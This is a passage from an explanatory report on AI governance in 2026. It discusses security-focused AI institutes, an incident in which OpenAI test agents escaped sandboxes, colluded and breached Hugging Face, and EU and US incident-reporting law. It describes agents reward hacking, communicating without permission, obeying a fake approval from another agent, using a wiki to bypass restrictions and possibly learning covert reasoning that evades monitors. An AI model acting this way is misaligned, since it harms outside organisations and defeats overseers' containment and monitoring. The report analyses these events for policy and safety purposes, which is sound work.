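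Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

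### Was the shift a mistake?

Defenders of the shift can argue that an institute with few specialists should spend their time on harms that could kill many people, and on questions that nobody outside government has the information to answer. Universities and regulators can study bias in released products without secret knowledge of weapons. Kyle adds that the public will not benefit from AI unless the government deals with its most serious risks. Governments may also be able to act faster on security. Yadav, though critical of the shift overall, notes that they can enforce existing cybersecurity and data protection rules, whereas the EU needed years of consultation to produce its AI Act.

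The move towards security can also be defended on political grounds. The American institute survived a change to an administration that disliked the word "safety", and continued to test models. It might have closed if it had insisted on keeping its old name and full remit.

Critics reply that security harms cannot be neatly separated from harms caused by bias. A medical model that misses a disease more often in one group of patients can also kill people, even though no attacker is involved. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, told Axios that trying to sort problems into separate categories for bias and dangerous content could "get very out of control very quickly". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the British change. The AI Now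 Institute saw the partnership with defence scientists as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. An institute that helps the armed forces adopt such models may find it harder to tell them that the models are unsafe.

Yadav's main objection is that governments have less reason to cooperate on shared problems if they treat AI as a race between rival powers. In September 2026, a security concern interrupted testing even between close allies, which supports this argument better than the name changes do.

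An institute with a security mandate can still be open. The US government has not published its framework, but the British institute disclosed its own testing failure and gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, which several other national institutes use. Wählisch recommends that Germany protect its institute with stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, so that a new government cannot easily redirect it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help independent testing firms meet high standards and study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, which it could do without US permission.

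## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a security failure and a safety failure

Between May and July 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a summary by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of its brief on the incident. The tests measured how well models could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so it relied heavily on containing them.

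OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with others |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents have caused; the tests later resume |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
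| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity; it makes the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announces it the next day |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and that some private test data had ended up in a public dataset. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its products or customer data.

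The number of agents surprised the investigators. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR report, as saying that 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face.

### Missing precautions

Cybersecurity practitioners have mostly blamed the breach on OpenAI's failure to take basic precautions, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, made this case to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, but OpenAI relied on sandboxes, software environments meant to isolate what runs inside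 them. Khlaaf called these "notoriously insecure". Newport, a computer scientist, wrote in July that the agents had done the kind of thing such tests are designed for, and that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness".

If this reading is right, precautions that developers already had should have been enough to stop the agents. OpenAI's investigation largely supports this. The company had monitors that search a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had at the time might have done less well, because during the investigation OpenAI made them better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

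OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure, and the tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The company had a warning in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Better monitoring would not have helped if nobody had acted on the alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

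Ordinary security would therefore probably have prevented this breach. But Newport's claim that the agents merely did what the test was for does not fit the later evidence. Their task was to exploit the test software, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct answer, apparently because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score them. OpenAI's August investigation found that the whole effort had not improved their scores, although Booth had reported in July that the stolen information helped them score higher.

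### Misaligned goals

Many safety researchers think the important question is why the agents attacked anyone at all. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the incident was clear evidence that society does not know how to build powerful agents "fully safely". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI system pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that better safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers have to fix the training but do not know how.

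If this reading is right, similar behaviour should turn up elsewhere, including under different safeguards, and it has. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside organisations. According to Booth, Anthropic had disclosed in April that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access. A single badly built sandbox cannot explain all these cases. However, many of them occurred in tests with lowered safeguards, so they do not show how often agents behave like this in ordinary use.

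OpenAI's analysis of the training also supports the safety researchers. It identified four patterns behind the breach:

- "reward hacking", which means completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher reward;
- persistence at tasks that seemed impossible;
- unauthorised communication;
- the adoption of goals from other agents.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident, so most of the trouble came from tasks that agents should probably have given up on. During training, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and contacted one another. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the probing, which may have made the later behaviour more likely.

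Some agents described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and took no part in it. Another wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm outside systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted an unauthorised approval and a deadline. Such over-compliance also leaves agents open to prompt injection. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help with both problems.

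The hundredfold improvement under ChatGPT's standard instructions shows that the behaviour depends strongly on conditions that a developer controls. The underlying tendency may remain, because the same model behaved much worse without those instructions.

### What OpenAI's label changed

In its first announcement, filed under "Security", OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", although it also mentioned a need for better alignment. By September its view had shifted. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI at first saw the breach "primarily as a security issue" and now understands that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. Both descriptions can be true, since a security failure is what happened to the computers and misalignment was the cause. A test based on intent would have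 forced a choice between them.

The choice of label affected how quickly OpenAI disclosed incidents. Earlier in the year, another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it to exchange messages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI classed this as misalignment. It had treated the Hugging Face breach as a traditional security incident, because the breach affected its own and other organisations' security, and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. OpenAI did not announce the wiki incident as promptly to the site's owner or the public. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story, and that some employees had known about it for weeks.

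Security teams are used to telling the victims of a breach what happened, but AI developers seem to have had no comparable practice for misalignment, even when it affected outsiders. OpenAI has since widened its notification practice. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes a continuing review in which the company contacts outsiders if its models may have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected them badly. This includes "agent spam", OpenAI's term for unwanted posts by agents on other people's websites.

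The same review found 53 cases in which agents had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites, under links the sites did not list publicly. Whether OpenAI classifies the leak as a security problem or an alignment problem makes little difference to the people in those images.

### Would ordinary security be enough for stronger agents?

Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that people should treat AI as a "normal technology" rather than a future superintelligence, call such incidents "primarily a security story". But they disagree with security practitioners who think old methods are enough. They focus on "AI control", security measures that keep an agent within limits even if its alignment fails. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem.

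Unlike many safety researchers, they expect extra money to achieve more in control than in alignment. They also don't think an agent outside human control is inherently catastrophic, and would defend against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts both diagnoses. In the press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". It is more worried about training, and warns that current methods can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them. Such agents may "knowingly violate safety instructions" and hide what they have done. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or shut down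 an AI system that acts on its own.

Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions for a breach like this one: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. If all three are necessary, removing any one would have prevented the breach. Security specialists and safety researchers can then both be right about this case, since better containment would have changed the environment and better training would have changed the goal. They disagree about which of these measures will still work as AI systems become more capable.

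A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a developer runs *N* agents. In a share *m* of the runs, the agent tries to leave its sandbox, and each attempt succeeds with probability *c*. The expected number of escapes is

*E* = *N* × *m* × *c*

With invented figures of 100,000 runs, *m* = 1% and *c* = 0.1%, the developer should expect one escape. If better instructions and training cut *m* by a factor of 100, the expected number falls to 0.01. But if the next model is capable enough to raise *c* to 10%, the expected number returns to one. Cutting *c* with a stronger sandbox would work just as well, until a more capable model raised *c* again. In the Hugging Face breach, agents also shared what they had learned, so one success could raise *c* for hundreds of others.

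Nobody knows how fast *c* will rise, but the breach shows that agents could defeat a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and approved. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company could not patch everything "a creative AI can do". The claim that stronger agents will defeat containment built to the standards of a nuclear plant is an extrapolation, because OpenAI's sandbox was nowhere near those standards. The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping these agents is no evidence that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

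Kapoor and Narayanan's cautious optimism is also an extrapolation. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is encouraging, but people mostly hear about incidents in which agents hid badly, so the known cases would look much the same if a few agents had hidden well.

Concealment is a particular problem for monitoring, because the monitors that would probably have caught this breach rely on models writing down reasoning that shows what they are about to do. Kapoor and Narayanan report that safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly. If that happens, monitoring, the precaution with the best evidence behind it in this case, could be among the first to fail. Physical isolation should hold up better because it does not depend on reading an agent's reasoning. The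 electricity network operator could keep its assistant off the internet with little difficulty, but isolation slows research and does not suit agents that need internet access, such as those sold for booking travel.

Developers can apply known precautions to every test without waiting for a theory of alignment, and strong evidence supports doing so. The case for more alignment research rests partly on forecasts and partly on what OpenAI found in its own training runs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that companies should build stronger containment and also prepare for the possibility that best practices "aren't really good enough".

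### Agents, companies and blame

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the whole discussion of misalignment. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the UN panel presents a familiar failure of design and oversight as a technical mystery about machines. They would hold OpenAI liable, which does not require accepting a disputed forecast of catastrophe.

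Their criticism of the panel's language is persuasive. The brief explains that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". But Tucker and colleagues quote a passage in which, to benefit the group, agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. A log can show that an agent mentioned a rule in its text and then broke it, but whether it did so "knowingly" or "willingly" depends on how one interprets the text. Techdirt and Singhal likewise object to "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

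Misalignment may still be the right diagnosis, because a model can do exactly what its training rewarded and still be misaligned, like the assistant that learns to leave out warnings. This diagnosis does not excuse the developer, who chose the training. Dramatic language does not necessarily protect a company either. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote of "rogue operations" by the agents in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but directed his complaints at OpenAI, including one about reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

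The panel is more hesitant about liability than its critics. According to Tucker and colleagues, the brief describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible pay, but one that raises difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. Causation and reasonable care look fairly manageable here. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the attack, and it had monitors that it did not use. A court would still have to decide what care the law required, but it would have plenty of evidence.

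The third difficulty is more serious. A company that expects to pay for a breach like this one has a good reason to switch its monitors on, but that incentive is weaker when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. A company also cannot use a technique that nobody has invented, even if it is liable for the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that preventing future incidents will still take research.

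### Safety as collective security

The UN panel also raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a question of "collective security", not only of how companies govern themselves. In diplomacy, collective security usually means that states treat a threat to one as a concern for all. The panel reasons that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, and that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

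The Hugging Face breach alone is weak evidence for this, because the two companies stopped it together and the harm was limited. The wiki and the dozens of organisations that OpenAI has notified are stronger evidence, because they had no part in OpenAI's tests and could not have checked its precautions. The panel does not claim that any of these incidents threatened a state, and it offers practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

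The phrase also adds to the confusion about the word "security". National security usually concerns a hostile power or a criminal, but here the threat could come from a company's mistake. If governments hand the subject to their defence and intelligence agencies, they may gain secret information about attacks but lose the open exchange of test results that safety researchers need. The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, so it could examine an agent that escaped from a commercial laboratory but not from a military one.

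OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the breach as a reason for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. It proposes that governments require developers, the services that run models, and users to secure the systems they control. This is sensible for organisations such as the network operator, which may face an agent that escaped from another organisation's test. But it also spreads the work of prevention to potential victims, who have to defend every system an agent might reach, when the developer can contain the agent at its source.

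## Incident reports, vulnerability disclosure and what evaluators publish

After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, a developer has to decide whom to tell and when. The tradition in safety reporting is to record harm and share the lesson as widely as possible, while the tradition in security disclosure is to first tell whoever can fix the weakness and delay publication until a fix is ready.

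### The same fault, reported twice

Imagine that the network operator's assistant recommends switching off the wrong line, and a planner catches the mistake just in time. Safety reporting would go roughly like this:

1. The planner writes down what happened, what harm it caused or nearly caused, and which AI system was involved.
2. The network operator sends the report to a regulator or an incident database.
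3. Analysts compare it with other reports and look for a pattern.
4. They publish the lesson, so that other operators can check their own assistants.

Wide publication costs little, because the lesson is mostly useful to people who want to avoid the mistake.

A week later, an engineer discovers that the bad advice came from a hidden instruction in a contractor's request. Publishing that lesson immediately could teach other people the trick, so security specialists would proceed differently:

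1. The engineer privately tells the company that built the assistant, or a national coordinator if the company doesn't answer.
2. The company confirms the weakness and agrees on a publication date with the engineer, often about 90 days away.
3. It prepares a repair and warns other developers whose products may share the weakness.
4. It releases the repair with a notice telling customers how urgent it is.
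5. The full details follow once most customers have installed the repair, if anyone publishes them at all.

Unlike safety reporting, this process often starts before anything has gone wrong, because researchers look for weaknesses that nobody has used yet.

A simple model shows when delay makes sense. Suppose a repair takes *T* weeks, and each week there is a chance *r* that attackers discover the weakness for themselves. The chance that they find it before the repair is ready is

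*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ

Publishing a weakness at once informs every attacker, but it also lets a share *s* of operators protect themselves, perhaps by switching off a feature. Waiting therefore does less harm if *p*, the chance that attackers find the weakness before it is repaired, is smaller than 1 − *s*. With a weekly chance *r* of 2% and a 12-week repair, *p* is about 22%, so waiting is clearly better if a warning would help half the operators. If attackers are already using the weakness, *p* is 1, and waiting only keeps the victims from knowing about it.

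The case for delay is weaker for many AI flaws. A developer can correct a faulty line of code in days, but nobody knows how to completely remove a language model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. If the repair takes 100 weeks, *p* rises to about 87%. Deciding whom to tell is also harder, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models.

### The OECD framework and its gap

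The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) follows the safety tradition. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm and the AI system involved, so that countries can compare their records. The OECD calls an event an incident if AI led to harm, and a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm.

The European Commission seeks to align EU incident monitoring with the framework "wherever possible", according to its draft guidance on reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), which an Italian banking-law site republished. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* reports that ETSI and ISO are considering building on the framework too.

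That article is a post on the OECD's website in which outside writers give their own views. They support the framework but warn that security specialists may not adopt it, because it lacks information they need. One of their examples is facial recognition. If a camera keeps failing to recognise people with certain features as human, the framework can record the harm and who suffered it. If people instead alter their faces so that a home security camera doesn't see them, defenders also need to know:

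- how easy the trick is;
- how many people know it;
- how common the camera is;
- whether other products share its components.

The writers say these facts fall outside the framework. Without them, a security team can't judge whether publication would help defenders more than attackers.

Requiring everyone to use security forms would not work either. The paper points out that detailed questions about attacks can obscure what matters in a human rights case, and that AI products, like contaminated lettuce, can kill people without anyone intending harm.

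The claim that all security incidents involve harm is too strong. A thief who has copied a model's weights but not run them has not yet hurt anyone, but the developer has still had a serious security incident. The OECD's category of hazards could cover such cases.

The OECD post proposes two remedies. One is to add security fields to the framework, for use only when they apply. The other is to flag security incidents and handle them in a parallel process, with a clear route for escalating a case from safety to security.

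Extra fields would keep the full account of an incident in one place, which suits cases like the Hugging Face breach that are both security and safety failures. But the record would contain information that attackers want, so a database meant to spread lessons would have to hide part of its contents. A parallel process protects that information better, but somebody has to choose it at the start, often before they know the cause. The planner in the example had no reason to suspect an attack for a week.

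Escalation also has to work in both directions. OpenAI first saw the Hugging Face breach as a security matter and only later as misalignment. By then its security team could have closed the case, even though other developers still needed to know how training had contributed to the breach. The best arrangement is probably one shared record of the harm for every incident, with a restricted attachment describing any weakness and a deadline for deciding whether to release the attachment.

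### Who has to report what in the EU

As of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). For the EU, the table covers Article 73 of the AI Act (from the European Commission's *Article 73* page), Article 55 (from artificialintelligenceact.eu), the voluntary Code of Practice and the Cyber Resilience Act.

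| Document | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | The national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
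| Code of Practice | The same, but it also names serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | The same as for Article 55 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | A national computer security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

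The deadlines under Article 73 run from the day the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. Those under the Code run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be much later if the model attacked someone with no connection to the developer.

Article 73 will have little practical effect until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. They follow the security tradition most closely, because the response team may delay passing on sensitive details while a manufacturer prepares a fix. The manufacturer must still inform affected users.

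Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must not alter the AI system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. This may frustrate security teams, who usually want to change the system as soon as they find an intruder. The provider can shorten the wait by sending a brief first report immediately, since Article 73 allows incomplete reports.

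Another rule limits duplicate reports. If a provider of certain high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. As a result, a cybersecurity authority might learn of a dangerous recommendation by one of these systems without the AI regulator being told.

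Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act also depend partly on intent. The Act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it. A manufacturer could argue that an escaped AI agent is not a malicious actor. The manufacturer might still have to report a severe incident, because that category depends on what happened to the product, not on who was responsible.

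### Is a cybersecurity breach a "serious incident"?

Articles 55 and 73 both use the term "serious incident", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
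- serious harm to property or the environment.

A cybersecurity breach is not on the list, so it counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes. The theft of model weights may not qualify. The developer could call it serious harm to property, but the developer still has its own copy, and the definition does not specify whether copying a file harms property. If the thieves also took personal data, the breach might infringe data protection duties. Whether the theft was reportable would then depend on that data rather than on how dangerous the model was.

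The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models. Even for high-risk systems, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions how people can consistently judge whether an incident is serious enough to report.

The Code of Practice avoids much of this uncertainty by naming serious cybersecurity breaches separately. These include cyberattacks, theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. As a signatory, OpenAI has promised to report such breaches within five days. Meta, which has not signed, could argue that a theft of weights alone is not reportable.

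The Commission seems to favour the Code's approach. In November 2025 it published a reporting template, based on the Code, that developers can use to show they comply with Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. But a template cannot widen the Act, and the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ*, in connection with its guidelines on general-purpose models, that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

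The Code's list serves the purpose of reporting better than the Act's definition, because regulators can do far more about stolen weights before somebody uses them than afterwards. If the EU wants every developer to report the theft of weights, it should add it to the Act's definition.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, so regulators did not have to compel it to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

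The Code supports that conclusion. The agents carried out a cyberattack, and OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were responsible, so the Code's five-day limit would have ended on 25 July. The Act's own definition is harder to satisfy because nobody is known to have been injured. The incident could meet it only if the cost to Hugging Face amounted to serious harm to property, or if the agents reached personal data.

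*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies at all, arguing that testing falls under the research exemption. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model under Article 3(63) and outside the Act's scope under Article 2(8).

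*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the two models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. The exemption for models "before they are placed on the market" fits the unreleased model much better. It would not obviously protect GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market.

There are several replies to the lawyers, none of them conclusive:

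- **The recital.** The European Commission's *Recital 115* page gives a reporting duty when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Development happens before release. However, a recital explains the law and can't override an article.
- **The duty to assess risk.** Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. This helps only if the model falls within the Act in the first place.
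- **Internal use.** The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model in a company's own system can count as being on the market, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. This would probably bring in an unreleased model that staff use for everyday work, but a model under test is a less certain case.
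- **Real-world testing.** Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, and the agents certainly reached the real world. But the Act defines such tests as ones that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

The lawyers' doubt is therefore reasonable, at least for the unreleased model. It also points to a weakness in the law. Developers often lower safeguards for tests, so a model may be more dangerous to outsiders before release than after. A broad exemption would leave regulators without reports from the pre-release period.

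### RubyGems and the limits of silence

In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the researchers as saying the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and said it could not confirm the more serious allegation.

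A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI had not reported the German wiki incident either.

Euractiv presents the missing RubyGems report as a failure to follow EU rules, but later acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. The facts known so far do not seem to show any of the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code would cover an attempted break-in only if it amounted to a serious breach. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the incident.

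A regulator that receives reports only of successful attacks does not learn how many attempts preceded them. Agents had apparently probed outsiders' systems in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. A brief notice to the AI Office at the time might have led someone to ask how OpenAI was containing its agents, although the office might not have acted on it.

Companies may hesitate to report incidents because they fear that they will seem to be admitting wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That reassurance is more convincing if regulators also investigate companies that don't report.

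### The AI Office asks questions

Three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents such companies, contrasts the requests with the office's "very cooperative" approach until then.

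dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks that summer by AI systems that had escaped control. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

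According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is reasonable to cover safety and security together, as these questions do, because the same incidents raise both.

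Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but a Commission spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

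The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission would not have to prove that anyone missed a reporting deadline, but it would still have to show that the research exemption did not apply. A formal case could therefore settle the legal question the lawyers have raised.

In an open letter described by Uuk, three campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to use its full range of penalties. The RubyGems incident supports their argument, because the Commission could hardly have asked about it if neither OpenAI nor the researchers had mentioned it.

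### Why American state laws might miss it too

California, New York and Illinois also require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds involve actual harm, which for one kind means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The breach did not qualify as any of those three.

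The fourth kind requires no harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, and could not tell whether the agents had hidden their actions. They thought the increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet.

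Their main criticism is that a company may have to investigate to find out whether these conditions apply, although the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. They propose that companies report whatever is most likely to change how the government or public understands the risk, including unexpected behaviour and failures of safeguards. Companies would have to report the most serious cases, such as theft of a model or loss of control, even if no harm resulted.

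A broader rule would produce more reports, many of them unimportant. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report less urgent events periodically, and combine and anonymise those reports. In an emergency, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it has dealt with the danger. EU law has similar staged reporting, but the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

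Arnold and Llerena also want governments to share what they learn. Some US state laws restrict the sharing of assessments of models that developers use internally, even though federal agencies know more about national security than states do. The EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so the EU and the US could share a warning without making it public.

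### What evaluators publish

People who test AI models face a similar choice between openness and secrecy before anything has gone wrong. *Audit Cards* (2025) identifies a lack of reporting standards as a barrier to transparency and proposes a standard summary to accompany AI audits. Canada's AI Safety Institute makes a fuller case in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry. It recommends that evaluators publish as much as they safely can and, at a minimum, state:

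- what question the test was meant to answer, and for which uses;
- what they measured, and how;
- which version of the model they tested, and with what settings;
- how uncertain the results are;
- whether they have a conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer.

The Canadian institute illustrates uncertainty with two models that answer 83 and 87 questions correctly out of 100. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is approximately

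√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points. A gap of four points is therefore poor evidence that the second model is better. A minister who saw only the two scores might draw the wrong conclusion, even though both were accurate.

The institute would withhold test questions with dangerous content, such as instructions for making weapons, and attack methods that could help people misuse a model. It would also withhold enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. An evaluator can usually still describe how it built a secret test and what the results mean. A buyer who wants to compare two agents' resistance to hijacking needs the success rates and the number of attempts, but not the wording of the attacks.

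These reasons for secrecy last for different lengths of time. Weapons data may have to stay secret indefinitely, but an attack method becomes less dangerous once developers have repaired the weakness, and test questions can become public when evaluators stop using them. If evaluators gave the reason for each omission and a date for reviewing it, outsiders could more easily tell whether information was withheld out of caution or to hide something.

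The amount of detail should also depend on the audience. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as other AI institutes, and developers, who may need full details to fix a weakness. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, similarly argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Sharing within the network lets a second institute check results that the public cannot, but the check is not fully independent if both institutes depend on the same developer for access.

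### Protection for outside researchers

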